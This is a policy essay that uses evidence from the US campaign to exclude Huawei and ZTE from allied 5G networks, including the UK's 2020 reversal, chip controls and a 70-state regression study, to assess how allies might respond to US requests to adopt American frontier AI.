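# Lessons from 5G vendor diplomacy for exporting frontier AI to allies

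## The 5G dispute and what exporting frontier AI involves

From 2018 the United States government asked other governments to keep two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile phone networks. It argued that the Chinese state could use the equipment to spy on traffic or switch a network off. Some governments agreed and removed the equipment, some announced restrictions but left much of it in place, and many kept buying it. By 2026 the United States was also asking its allies to build artificial intelligence (AI) on American chips and models. It was asking the same of swing states, the countries that both the United States and China court and that have committed to neither. The 5G dispute has left eight years of evidence on how governments respond to such requests. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on what each technology consists of and who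 controls it after the sale.

### Inside a mobile network

A mobile network has two parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, radios and base-station computers that connect phones to the rest of the network, and it accounts for most of what operators spend on equipment. The core network identifies users, routes calls and data, and handles billing. It is the more sensitive part because all traffic crosses it. In fourth-generation (4G) networks, the line between the two was clear, so a government could let a supplier it did not fully trust sell radios while keeping that supplier out of the core. The United Kingdom did this (Rasser and Riikonen 2020, *Open Future*).

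5G weakens the separation between the core and the radio network. Self-driving vehicles and remote surgery cannot tolerate much delay, so engineers move some of the core's functions closer to the radios. The Australian Government (2018) concluded from this that "the distinction between the core and the edge will disappear over time" ("edge" being the older word for the radio side), and that no combination of technical controls would sufficiently reduce the risk. If that is right, a government that wants to restrict a supplier has to keep it out of the radio network too, where most of the cost lies, instead of cheaply walling off the core.

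Governments feared espionage and shutdown. Whoever builds and maintains a network is well placed to copy what passes through it. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021) quotes Thomas Donahue, a former senior director for cyber operations on the US National Security Council staff, who thought shutdown was the greater problem because a Chinese-owned network could fail in a large crisis. Rasser and Riikonen point out that the maker of a radio network is normally the only source of its software updates, spare parts and servicing. A manufacturer under orders from its government could therefore shut a network down without a secret flaw in the equipment, either by sending a harmful update or by no longer sending anything.

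These arguments were about what a supplier could be made to do, and they did not rest on a known attack. Australia's test was whether a vendor was likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law, so a vendor could fail it without a single defect in its products. Huawei replied, in a statement reproduced by Engadget (2018), that it had supplied Australia safely for close to 15 years. That may well be true, but it does not address what Beijing might order the company to do in the future. The Center for American Progress (2020), a policy institute in Washington, observed that operators and their regulators saw the security risks as theoretical and hard to quantify, and the cost of choosing another supplier as immediate. China's government still rejects the premise. In *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), a report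 by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, a Commerce Ministry spokesman objects to the "politicization of technological issues".

Officials, especially in Europe, began to use the term "high-risk vendors" for suppliers that a government judges vulnerable to interference by a foreign state. In 5G, the term has in practice meant Huawei and ZTE, even where the legal text names no companies.

### Five manufacturers, none of them American

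Five companies make nearly all the world's radio network equipment: Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Together they held 96 percent of the market in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Dell'Oro in Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026). Papers from the early years of the dispute often refer to four major vendors, though not always the same four. The Center for American Progress includes Samsung but not ZTE, while the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, includes ZTE but not Samsung.

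Neither list includes an American company. The United States had led the field for much of the twentieth century through AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs. Rubin and colleagues attribute the decline to the antitrust break-up of AT&T, companies that preferred short-term profit to long research programmes, and a government that did not notice in time, though they acknowledge that the exact causes are disputed. By the time 5G arrived, no American firm could sell an operator a complete network.

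American firms did sell parts to Huawei. According to the Congressional Research Service, 33 of Huawei's 92 main suppliers in 2018 were American, and Huawei said in 2019 that it had bought about $11 billion of American supplies in a year. The United States could therefore hurt Huawei by cutting off components, but it had no comparable American vendor to offer other countries.

Huawei remained the world's largest supplier of network equipment despite the pressure. It held about 30 percent of the market in the first half of 2021 and still led in the first half of 2026, when it gained share outside China, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*. Some of that gain came from fast-growing optical and routing products, so it is weak evidence about 5G radios.

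### From the 2012 investigation to the position in 2026

- October 2012: The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published an investigative report on Huawei and ZTE as a national security issue.
- December 2017 to August 2018: Congress barred Huawei equipment from certain Defense Department networks, then barred all federal agencies from buying it and grant recipients from spending federal money on it.
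- 23 August 2018: Australia issued the guidance to its carriers that contains the "extrajudicial directions" test. The text names no company, but Huawei announced that the government had told it and ZTE that they could not supply 5G technology. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, called Australia the first country to forbid its carriers explicitly to work with the two firms.
- May 2019: President Trump signed an order against telecom equipment from companies under a foreign adversary's control. The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List, so that American firms needed a licence to supply them.
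- 2020: The European Union agreed its 5G Security Toolbox, a set of measures that member states could apply to risky suppliers. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, treat it as the start of the story that led to the EU's 2026 proposal.
- May and August 2020: The Commerce Department widened its foreign direct product rule, which reaches goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The change cut Huawei off from the most advanced chips made in Taiwan.
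- January 2026: The European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act with a 36-month deadline for phasing out risky suppliers. Member states have since asked for a more flexible one, as Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports.
- Late November 2026: EU governments reportedly dropped the part of the proposal that would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, gives fear of Chinese economic retaliation as the reason. Huawei itself remains exposed to restrictions on critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

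*Backfire*, a study highly critical of the export controls from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports how widely Huawei's 5G equipment was used as of September 2025. Nine American allies still had it in their networks: Hungary, Iceland, Italy, South Korea, Spain, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey. Six more were phasing it out: Belgium, France, Germany, Poland, Romania and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, 12 countries had bans, and another 10 had kept Huawei out without a ban.

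The count mixes two kinds of compliance. Formal compliance is a law, ban or official statement that meets the American request, even if Huawei equipment stays in place. Installed compliance is the absence of that equipment from working networks. A country that is "phasing out" Huawei has complied formally but has removed only some of the equipment. The 10 countries without a ban have none of the equipment in their networks, although they have no law or official statement against it.

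### Four ways to export frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Using these models requires several layers of technology, together called the AI stack: chips, the data centres and cloud services that house them, the models themselves, and the applications people use. A country can import any of these layers without the others. Official American documents now often use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, but the layers are the same.

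Chips are the form closest to ordinary trade. A foreign buyer of American AI chips owns them and can run any model on them, including a Chinese one. The American government has most control before shipment, when it can refuse a licence or attach conditions to one. Its control weakens afterwards, partly because a data centre in one country can rent out computing power to a customer in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule in November 2026 to stop buyers from getting round export controls in this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

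An American company can also keep ownership of the chips and run a data centre abroad itself. This gives the host country's courts and police some power over the hardware, but it does not give the host the ability to run the data centre alone. The American operator decides who may use the chips, can monitor for misuse and can cut off a customer.

A user who accesses a model over the internet sends requests to the provider's servers and receives answers. Nothing is shipped, and the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the provider. The provider can record requests, refuse them, replace the model overnight or close the account.

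A developer that transfers the weights gives up nearly all of that control. It may give a copy to one foreign government or company, or publish an open-weight model that anyone can download. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer's help and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

A 5G base station falls somewhere in the middle of this range. The operator owns it and can run it day to day without the manufacturer, but over the years it needs the manufacturer's updates and parts. Buyers who use a model over the internet are more exposed, because the service can stop within minutes. They are less exposed if they download the weights, which keep working whatever happens to relations with the supplier's government. The fear of shutdown that drove the 5G dispute should therefore matter a great deal when the export is internet access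 to a model, and hardly at all when it is the weights.

A provider that can cut off a customer can also enforce safety rules, such as a ban on using the model to attack computer networks, but a developer that has handed over the weights can do neither. This creates a conflict for the exporter, because the forms of delivery that a wary government would most easily accept are the ones in which American safety rules are hardest to enforce. Actual deals often combine several forms, and the American export programme exists to sell them in bundles. The Commerce Department had chosen 33 consortia for the programme by November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

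### Asking for exclusion and asking for adoption

In the 5G dispute, American officials asked other states to exclude a Chinese supplier, whereas with AI they ask states to adopt an American supplier and often to exclude a Chinese one too. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it limits what anyone can infer about AI exports from the 5G dispute.

Asking allies to exclude Huawei was simpler than asking them to adopt American AI. Governments that agreed to exclude Huawei bought from Swedish, Finnish or South Korean suppliers, so Washington could plausibly say that it was not seeking sales for American firms. Some states could comply without changing anything, like the 10 countries that did not use Huawei but had no ban on it. Adoption requires someone to sign contracts and keep paying, and a state can do this while its companies and ministries also use Chinese models. American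 firms also profit from every sale, which gives sceptical buyers a reason to discount what American officials say about security.

Adopting American AI also creates dependence on Washington, of the same kind as the dependence on Beijing that excluding Chinese 5G vendors was meant to prevent. Australia's 5G test could also apply to American companies, because the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), the Australian agency that now issues the guidance, says the test isn't based on a list of vendors or countries. A state that applied the same reasoning to AI would have to ask whether Washington could give an American cloud company orders that conflicted with local law.

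The 5G record is therefore direct evidence for only half of the American request, that governments give up a Chinese product many of their operators liked. For the other half, that they buy American AI, Huawei's own sales abroad are probably a better comparison, because they too involved a government-backed supplier selling critical infrastructure to states that had reason to worry about that government.

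The first question to ask of the 5G record is which states will build on American AI, which will buy from both sides, and how much American policy can change those choices. Sales figures alone will not answer it, because they can include deals that industry would have pursued without the policy. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve such deals.

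The second question is whether a buyer of American AI would accept safety conditions, and whether anyone could tell years later if the buyer was still meeting them. These conditions are requirements on testing, security, monitoring or permitted use that are meant to apply after export. The experience of telecom regulators is relevant because they have written security requirements for foreign equipment and tried to enforce them on operators who had paid for it and did not want to replace it.

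## The tools of the American campaign and what each achieved

The United States used four tools to get Huawei out of other countries' networks. It threatened to share less intelligence, asked governments to sign declarations on 5G security, cut Huawei off from advanced chips and encouraged other equipment suppliers. The chip controls did the most to change an ally's policy, in Britain in 2020. Washington could also impose them without the agreement of the governments buying the equipment, because they applied to Huawei and its suppliers.

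### Threats to share less intelligence

In March 2019 Richard Grenell, the American ambassador in Berlin, warned Germany's economics minister in a letter that the United States could not keep up the same level of cooperation with German security agencies if Germany let Huawei or other Chinese vendors supply its 5G network. *Drop Huawei or See Intelligence Sharing Pared Back, U.S. Tells Germany* (2019), a Wall Street Journal report carried by China-US Focus, describes this as the first known explicit warning of its kind to an ally. Grenell threatened to reduce cooperation, not end it, as Mobile World Live noted, and he suggested Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung as alternatives.

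German politicians reacted badly. *Merkel to discuss cybersecurity with global partners* (Davis, 2019) reported that members of Chancellor Merkel's own party said they had no need of "tips from US ambassadors". *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023), which compares Japan, Britain and Germany, describes a more mixed reaction. German officials took the threat seriously, but many people found the ambassador heavy-handed, and past American spying on German officials made the warning look hypocritical. Seven months after the letter, Germany published security requirements that still allowed Huawei to supply equipment. The paper also mentions that some of the intelligence that worried German officials about Huawei came from the United States. Sharing it may have influenced them more than the threat to withhold other intelligence.

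Britain had more to lose because it belonged to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in May 2019 that Huawei's involvement in British 5G could compromise American intelligence sharing. Britain still gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020. Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab assured Parliament that the choice of 5G suppliers had no bearing on intelligence sharing, according to a Reuters report published by London South East. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform, quoted in AFP's *Pompeo takes on growing rift with Brexit Britain* (2020), thought the British had not taken the threats very seriously and would soon learn whether that was a mistake.

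Britain publicly defied the American threat to restrict intelligence sharing, although it was the ally for which the threat should have mattered most. Within days, Pompeo said in London of the Five Eyes relationship that "it is strong, it will remain", and Business Insider reported that the administration had abandoned the threat. Carrying it out would have hurt the United States too, since Britain sends intelligence as well as receiving it.

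Dependence on American protection can influence a government even without an explicit threat. Japan kept Huawei out from December 2018 without a public ultimatum. Statistical comparisons across many countries test that kind of influence better than two quarrels with ambassadors and ministers.

### Declarations and the Clean Network

The State Department also asked governments to sign joint declarations on 5G security. Poland signed one in September 2019. The text on the White House website commits both countries to "trusted and reliable suppliers" and lists what governments should check when evaluating a supplier: whether a foreign government controls it without independent judicial review, whether its ownership is transparent, and whether it has a record of ethical conduct under laws that enforce transparency. Huawei would probably fail the first test, but the declaration names no company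 and leaves that judgement to each government. It also sets no deadline or penalty.

Huawei was not alarmed by the declaration. The head of its Polish business said that Warsaw had guaranteed "that no vendor will be excluded", according to fDi Intelligence's *Huawei still keen to lead Poland’s digital transformation*. This is Huawei's account of a private assurance, but nothing in the declaration contradicts it. Poland had no formal way to withdraw risky equipment until it passed a new cybersecurity law, according to Poland Insight's *Poland Introduces Regulations on High-Risk ICT Suppliers to Protect National Cybersecurity*.

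President Karol Nawrocki signed that law in February 2026, more than six years after the declaration. It gives affected organisations seven years to remove a high-risk supplier's products, and he complained that they would not be compensated (Notes from Poland, 2026). The draft set a limit of four years for critical functions of telecom networks. Nawrocki also sent the provisions on high-risk suppliers to the Constitutional Tribunal, which could strike them down (Clifford Chance, *Poland*, 2026). The law implements an EU directive, so it is weak evidence that the American declaration eventually worked.

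In 2020 the State Department gathered such commitments into the Clean Network programme. It began in April with a "Clean Path" for 5G traffic at American diplomatic facilities. In August Pompeo added five more areas, including app stores, cloud computing and undersea cables, according to Fidler's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both governments and companies could join, and by late November Pompeo counted 53 "Clean Countries" and 180 telecom companies.

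Bulgaria joined the Clean Network in October 2020, and its government's statement named no vendor, according to KFGO, an American radio station. Keith Krach, the State Department official in charge, said at the time that 27 of NATO's 30 members now belonged. In September 2025, ITIF counted 12 of those 30 countries that still had Huawei equipment in their 5G networks. Six were phasing it out, and six had no plan to remove it entirely. At most three NATO members had been outside the Clean Network, so at least nine of the countries Krach had counted as members still had Huawei equipment.

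The programme may have had more effect on companies than on governments. Telefónica's German subsidiary announced in December 2019 that it would use Huawei antennas. It later declared itself a "5G Clean Path company" that would stop using untrusted vendors in the "near future". An operator can carry out such a promise directly, whereas a government that signs a declaration still has to pass a law and make operators obey it.

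### Cutting off the chips

The chip controls took effect in three steps. The first, the Entity List licence requirement of May 2019, usually covered foreign-made products only if they had more than 25 percent American content, which left many of Huawei's components unrestricted. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and its subsidiary HiSilicon could design replacements for many American chips and have them made in Asia.

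In May 2020 the U.S. Commerce Department changed the foreign direct product rule to close that route. A foreign factory now needed an American licence to make a Huawei-designed chip if it used equipment or software based on controlled American technology, however little American content the chip contained. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such tools. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies until August, when the department extended the rule to foreign-made chips generally. The department said it aimed to restrict them "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

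An ally could ignore a warning from Pompeo, or sign a declaration and do nothing, but it could not exempt its operators from the effects of this rule. If Huawei could not get chips, even a government that trusted the company completely would have to ask whether it could deliver equipment and what components that equipment would contain. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. may soon change its mind about Huawei*, wrote at the time that the security argument had "largely" failed to persuade, but that the attack on Huawei's supply chain might succeed.

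### The British reversal of 2020

On 28 January 2020, the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the 5G access network, the radio side, but exclude it from the core. The government's technical advisers at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, believed they could manage the remaining risk. They relied partly on a centre in Banbury, owned by Huawei but directed by the NCSC, that examined the company's products.

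In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament defied their own government by backing an amendment to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2022. The government, which had an 80-seat majority, won by only 24 votes. In mid-April, officials told Bloomberg they doubted Parliament would pass the legislation on Huawei's role. *The U.K. may not let Trump-target Huawei build part of its 5G* (Donaldson, 2020) cites two people familiar with the government's thinking who called passage difficult, if not impossible. The pandemic had made dependence on China look riskier, and Beijing's plan for a security law in Hong Kong soon added to anger at China. By May there were about 50 rebels, enough to defeat the government, according to Krolikowski and Hall.

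The United States changed the chip rule on 15 May. About a week later the Telegraph reported that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had told officials to plan for Huawei's complete removal within a few years. The NCSC announced a new review of Huawei the following day. On 14 July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027.

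Johnson had apparently made up his mind before the technical review began, but the NCSC's published analysis is too specific for the review to have been only a pretext. The NCSC had already studied the 2019 Entity Listing, found its effects manageable, and taken it into account in January. The new rule was different in two ways. The Banbury centre legally belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List, so the rule could stop Huawei from sending the centre products and designs to inspect. Huawei would also have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips, or build chips without American tools, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, inspectors would face hastily changed products from a company whose software engineering they already thought poor. The NCSC estimated that supply problems would start within three to twelve months.

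The American rule made Huawei's equipment harder to check and support, and the British government cited that, rather than new evidence that Huawei spied for China, as its reason for a ban. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* adds that its experts had warned in January that further sanctions could change their assessment, so the argument predated the July announcement. The UK government's later legal order, *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction*, applies the same reasoning by banning equipment, outside fibre access networks, if Huawei altered its manufacture or supply chain because of the American rule changes.

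But the technical assessment explains only part of the decision. The NCSC recommended against using redesigned 5G equipment, but it was willing to keep managing the risks of equipment already in place. It also considered removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks, and concluded that the risks of doing so "far outweighed" those of keeping it. That objection was mostly to replacing a lot of equipment quickly, so it applies much less to a seven-year removal limited to 5G. Still, something else must account for the removal deadline. In a letter to MPs posted on the website of the Conservative MP Richard Drax, the writer, apparently Digital Secretary Oliver Dowden, mentions colleagues who wanted Huawei removed altogether and says he set the 2027 timetable "in light of these concerns and the new analysis from the NCSC".

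American politicians and British ministers both had reasons to slant their accounts of why Britain banned Huawei. City AM's *Trump on UK’s Huawei U-turn* reported that President Trump said of the decision, "I did this myself for the most part". Health Secretary Matt Hancock told Sky News that the ban rested on a technical assessment. The Observer, in an article reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), reported that officials had privately told Huawei the reasons were partly "geopolitical" and had given it the impression that the ban might be reviewed if Trump lost the election. Bloomberg pointed out that the Observer did not explain how it got this information.

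After Trump lost the 2020 election, Huawei promptly asked Britain to review its 5G ban, as The Independent's *Huawei says UK 5G ban should be reconsidered after Trump loss* describes. Britain kept the ban and gave it a legal basis in 2021. This counts against the idea that ministers were only placating Trump, but not conclusively, because the Biden administration kept the sanctions on Huawei.

The supply cut probably explains the timing of the reversal and the ban on new equipment, while Parliament was probably responsible for the removal deadline. The intelligence threat explains little, because Britain defied it in January and gave way only after Pompeo had withdrawn it. American and parliamentary pressure overlapped, though. Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist in 2020 that "there's an American concern and a parliamentary concern", and he said that some of the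 MPs were Atlanticists, so part of the parliamentary pressure was indirect American influence. Johnson might well have had to concede an exit date without the chip rule, but the rule let him present his change of course as a technical necessity.

### Finding someone else to buy from

Britain moved more slowly against Huawei where there was no good substitute. In mobile access networks, excluding Huawei left two major suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. The NCSC thought this was bad for resilience but accepted it. In fibre broadband, only Nokia would have been left until a newcomer, the American firm Adtran, could expand. The NCSC therefore let Huawei keep selling fibre equipment for a transitional period, although it said that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended exclusion there too.

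Washington's longer-term answer was Open RAN. An operator normally buys the radios and base-station computers for an area from one manufacturer, because each manufacturer connects them in its own way. Open RAN replaces those private connections with published standards, so an operator can combine one company's radios with another's software. This suited the United States, whose firms made chips and software but not complete mobile networks. But the operator, or someone it hires, has to make the parts work together and find out whose part is at fault when they don't. The United States could also offer development loans to help countries buy non-Chinese equipment, but these loans only help once a supplier has suitable equipment to sell.

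Other governments wanted new suppliers too. Johnson reportedly proposed an alliance of ten democracies to create them, and Japan offered a 15 percent tax cut for firms investing in 5G infrastructure. Krolikowski and Hall say Japan's ban on Huawei benefited two domestic manufacturers, NEC and Fujitsu, which had been minor players in 5G.

This help came too late for the operators who had to choose 5G vendors in 2019 and 2020. It had not changed the market much by 2026, when the five established manufacturers still made nearly all radio equipment. Open RAN had spread further as a technical standard than their dominance suggests, since the established firms can also sell compatible equipment, but it had not produced a large new supplier, American or otherwise.

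### Success or backfire?

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations called the British ban an important win for the Trump administration's effort to block Huawei's expansion. Restrictions multiplied in 2020, and the chip controls severely damaged Huawei's phone business. According to ITIF, Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered to only 4 percent by the end of 2024. Huawei sold Honor, its budget brand, but kept making phones under its own name. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, named after the official who ran the Clean Network, therefore exaggerates when it says the controls forced Huawei to sell its "5G smartphone business".

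The rule did much less damage to Huawei's network business, the main security worry, than to its phone business. This was partly because Huawei had stockpiled large numbers of base-station chips before the rule took effect. Base stations also need far fewer chips than phones do, so a stockpile lasts longer.

ITIF argues in *Backfire*, published in October 2025, that the controls hurt American firms and made Huawei stronger. Huawei had begun preparing after the 2012 congressional report and spent heavily on research and its own chips and software. The Chinese state helped by providing about $30 billion for chip plants after the 2019 listing. Huawei's replacement for Google's Android now runs on more than a billion devices. Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024.

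Huawei's share of the world market doesn't show that the campaign to keep it out of allied networks failed, because a company can hold its global share through domestic sales while losing foreign customers. China provided 59 percent of Huawei's revenue in 2019 and 71 percent in 2024, while the company's sales elsewhere shrank. State-owned Chinese operators awarded it more than half the value of some very large 5G contracts.

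ITIF also estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. It assumes that without the controls Huawei would have kept spending about a third of its operating costs on American suppliers, and that it actually spent 15 percent. The 15 percent is a deliberately cautious guess, because the licences that allowed these sales are not public. The estimated loss is about $8 billion a year, which is plausible compared with the roughly $11 billion that Huawei was buying before the controls. But the estimate counts only sales to Huawei, and American chipmakers probably recovered some of the money by selling to the phone makers that took Huawei's customers. These included Honor, which could import foreign chips again once Huawei had sold it.

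The best evidence for ITIF's argument is a single case. Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines, had to stop supplying Huawei, but its Japanese rival Advantest did not. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024, and Teradyne's fell by roughly as much. Here the controls moved business from an American company to an ally's without depriving Huawei of anything. ITIF concludes that the United States should apply such controls jointly with allies or not at all.

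ITIF wants the United States to press more countries to ban Huawei, but thinks that bans and persuasion would have been enough without the controls. The British case is evidence against this view, because persuasion had failed there in January 2020 and Britain banned Huawei after the United States cut off the company's chips. If the controls helped to bring about that ban, it is a benefit to weigh against the $33 billion.

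Both views are partly right because they concern different outcomes. The controls damaged Huawei's phone business and helped change one important ally's position. But they did not destroy the company, and they gave it and the Chinese government a strong reason to stop depending on American suppliers.

### Which tools have a counterpart in AI

Chip controls carry over to AI most directly, because AI depends on advanced chips even more than 5G does. They can limit how many AI systems Huawei can offer abroad. ITIF reported that in late 2025 Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, and some analysts expected it to struggle outside China. The risk of encouraging a competitor also carries over. When Washington blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls, Huawei's AI chips gained in the Chinese market almost immediately.

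A supply cut would do less against Chinese open-weight models than it did against Huawei. Britain worried about Huawei because British networks would need new equipment and support for years. A downloaded model keeps working without its developer, on any suitable chips, including American ones. Controls might slow development of the next version, but they would not give users a reason to stop using the current one.

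The United States could easily seek similar declarations on AI, but governments could again sign them without committing to much. A declaration would be more useful than the Polish one if it named the suppliers it excluded, set a date and provided for checks. Threats to limit intelligence sharing would be as hard to believe as Pompeo's if they were as broad. A narrower rule, such as refusing to connect classified systems to a network that runs Chinese models, would be more credible because the United States could apply it without giving up the whole relationship.

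The largest difference between the 5G campaign and AI exports is that the United States now has a product of its own to withhold. Washington had no 5G network to deny Britain or Germany, so it had to threaten to cut back something unrelated, such as intelligence sharing. With AI, it can attach terms to chip licences or model access.

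## Security dependence as a predictor of compliance

American threats did little to move Britain or Germany, but a government that relies on American protection might avoid Huawei without being threatened. In *The US Way or Huawei?* (Journal of Chinese Political Science, 2023), Christie and colleagues tested this idea on 70 states. States that hosted many US troops or bought many US arms were much less likely to let Huawei into their 5G networks without restrictions, but few banned it outright.

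### Seventy states on a four-point scale

The sample is the top third of the International Monetary Fund's ranking of countries by GDP, leaving out the two rivals themselves. For each state, the researchers searched Google News for "Huawei", "5G" and the country's name, usually settled on three or four reports, and gave the state a score for its position as of 15 October 2021:

- **4, full ban:** six states (Australia, Japan, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom).
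- **3, considerable restrictions:** 23 states, including Canada, France, Germany and India. A state also qualified if it had signed a 5G security agreement with the United States, or if its main operators had chosen other suppliers.
- **2, open approach:** 23 states, including Brazil, South Korea and Turkey, where Huawei was running trials or seemed likely to get contracts.
- **1, full use:** 18 states, including Hungary, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia.

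Three states used Huawei freely for every one that banned it.

### Threat, protection and trade

Christie and colleagues took three explanations from international relations theory and tested each with its own set of measures.

One hypothesis is that states react to the threat they see in China, either resisting it by rejecting Huawei or appeasing it by accepting the company. The measures were GDP, military spending, the distance from a state's capital to Beijing, and whether that distance was under 6,000 kilometres. Richer states and bigger military spenders were more likely to restrict Huawei, and both results were significant at the 5 percent level. Distance made no difference on either measure, which fits poorly with a theory that nearby powers seem the most threatening.

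In the patron-client explanation, the United States provides security and expects loyalty in return, above all in how its clients deal with its main adversary. The measures of security dependence were a formal alliance or partnership with Washington, the number of US troops in the country, and the American share of its arms imports. All three were associated with a tougher line on Huawei. The result for troops was significant at the 1 percent level, for arms imports at 5 percent, and for alliance only at 10 percent.

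The trade explanation comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that a state that depends on another for trade will accommodate its wishes. Of six trade measures, only the share of imports from China was statistically significant, at the 5 percent level. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a more restrictive position were less than half as large. Exports to China had no significant effect, although Hirschman's argument implies that a government afraid of losing Chinese customers would give way. Trade with the United States did not predict a country's position, whether measured by imports, exports or the total.

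They then calculated how likely states at the low and high ends of each protection measure were to take each of the two extreme positions, holding the other measures at their averages. The last column follows by subtraction.

| State | Full use of Huawei | Full ban | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 40.69% | 2.13% | 57.18% |
| US ally | 20.37% | 5.97% | 73.66% |
| Fewest US troops | 44.38% | 2.23% | 53.39% |
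| Most US troops | 5.12% | 25.26% | 69.62% |
| No US arms imports | 31.47% | 3.68% | 64.85% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 7.50% | 18.08% | 74.42% |

In these figures, American protection mostly moved states from open use of Huawei to partial restriction rather than a full ban. An otherwise average ally was by far most likely to restrict Huawei partially, and it was more than three times as likely to use Huawei freely as to ban it. Even at the maximum number of US troops, the chance of a full ban was only about one in four.

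### The odds behind the troop figures

In the troop figures, the odds of full use and the odds of a full ban change by the same factor, about 15, even though the probability of full use falls by 39 percentage points and that of a full ban rises by only 23. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. For full use they fall from 0.4438/0.5562, or about 0.80, to 0.0512/0.9488, or about 0.054. For a full ban they rise from 0.0223/0.9777, or about 0.023, to 0.2526/0.7474, or about 0.34.

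This is a consequence of the method, which is called ordered logit. It suits outcomes that have a clear order but no measurable distance between the steps. The model supposes that each state has an underlying, unobserved degree of hostility to Huawei, and that the state moves up a category whenever this crosses a cut-off. For a single measure *x*, such as troops, and any cut-off *m*, the model is:

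ln [ P(above *m*) / P(at or below *m*) ] = β*x* − τ*ₘ*

Each cut-off has its own constant τ, but they all share one coefficient β. When *x* rises from *a* to *b*, the constant cancels out, and the odds of being above any cut-off are multiplied by e raised to the power β(*b* − *a*). The odds ratio for not using Huawei freely (being above the lowest cut-off) must therefore equal the odds ratio for a full ban (being above the highest).

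The matching ratios are therefore an assumption and are not evidence of how states behave. Troops might do a lot to discourage free use and very little to produce bans, and this model could not detect that. Christie and colleagues also ran other models, including one that drops the assumption, and got similar results. However, the data include only six bans, too few for any model to reveal much about bans in particular, and the 25.26 percent is the least reliable of the troop figures.

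The troop measure is also logarithmic. Ten times as many troops roughly doubles the odds of a more restrictive position, whether the increase is from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Japan banned Huawei, while South Korea left the choice to its operators. Yet the model predicts almost the same position for both, because South Korea hosts about half as many US troops as Japan, a small difference on this scale.

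### Australia, Japan and South Korea

*Decoupling from China* (Lee, Han and Zhu, 2022) compares how Washington's three closest Asian allies responded to its campaign against Huawei. Australia acted most directly and banned Huawei before the United States did. Japan was just as decisive but kept quiet about it. South Korea's response was muted. The researchers conclude that each ally responded more to its own assessment of the risk from Huawei than to diplomatic pressure from the Trump administration.

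Australia, Japan and South Korea had similar reasons to hesitate. China was each country's largest trading partner, and each had long tried to combine an American alliance with good relations with Beijing. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Decoupling Chinese Technology and US Alliance Management*, an edited extract from their article, Lee and colleagues describe an "alliance halo", the expectation that allies will support each other even on matters their treaty does not cover. South Korea, which did not share Washington's view of the risk, saw this expectation as entrapment in someone else's dispute. Australia and Japan already wanted to limit China's role in the region, and Australia influenced Washington's view of Huawei.

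If Australia helped persuade the United States, its ban was hardly compliance with US demands. Australia also hosts far fewer US troops than South Korea does. Sullivan and Bateman (2025) take a similar view of other countries in *China Decoupling Beyond the United States*, arguing that Germany, Japan and India are moving away from Chinese technology in different ways, depending on their domestic circumstances and their relations with Beijing.

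Evidence from three countries cannot refute a pattern found across 70, and a government that depends on Washington has good reason to present its decision as independent. The two studies are also compatible, since dependence on American protection may make a government more willing to restrict Huawei while its own view of China determines how far the restrictions go.

### How far to trust the regression

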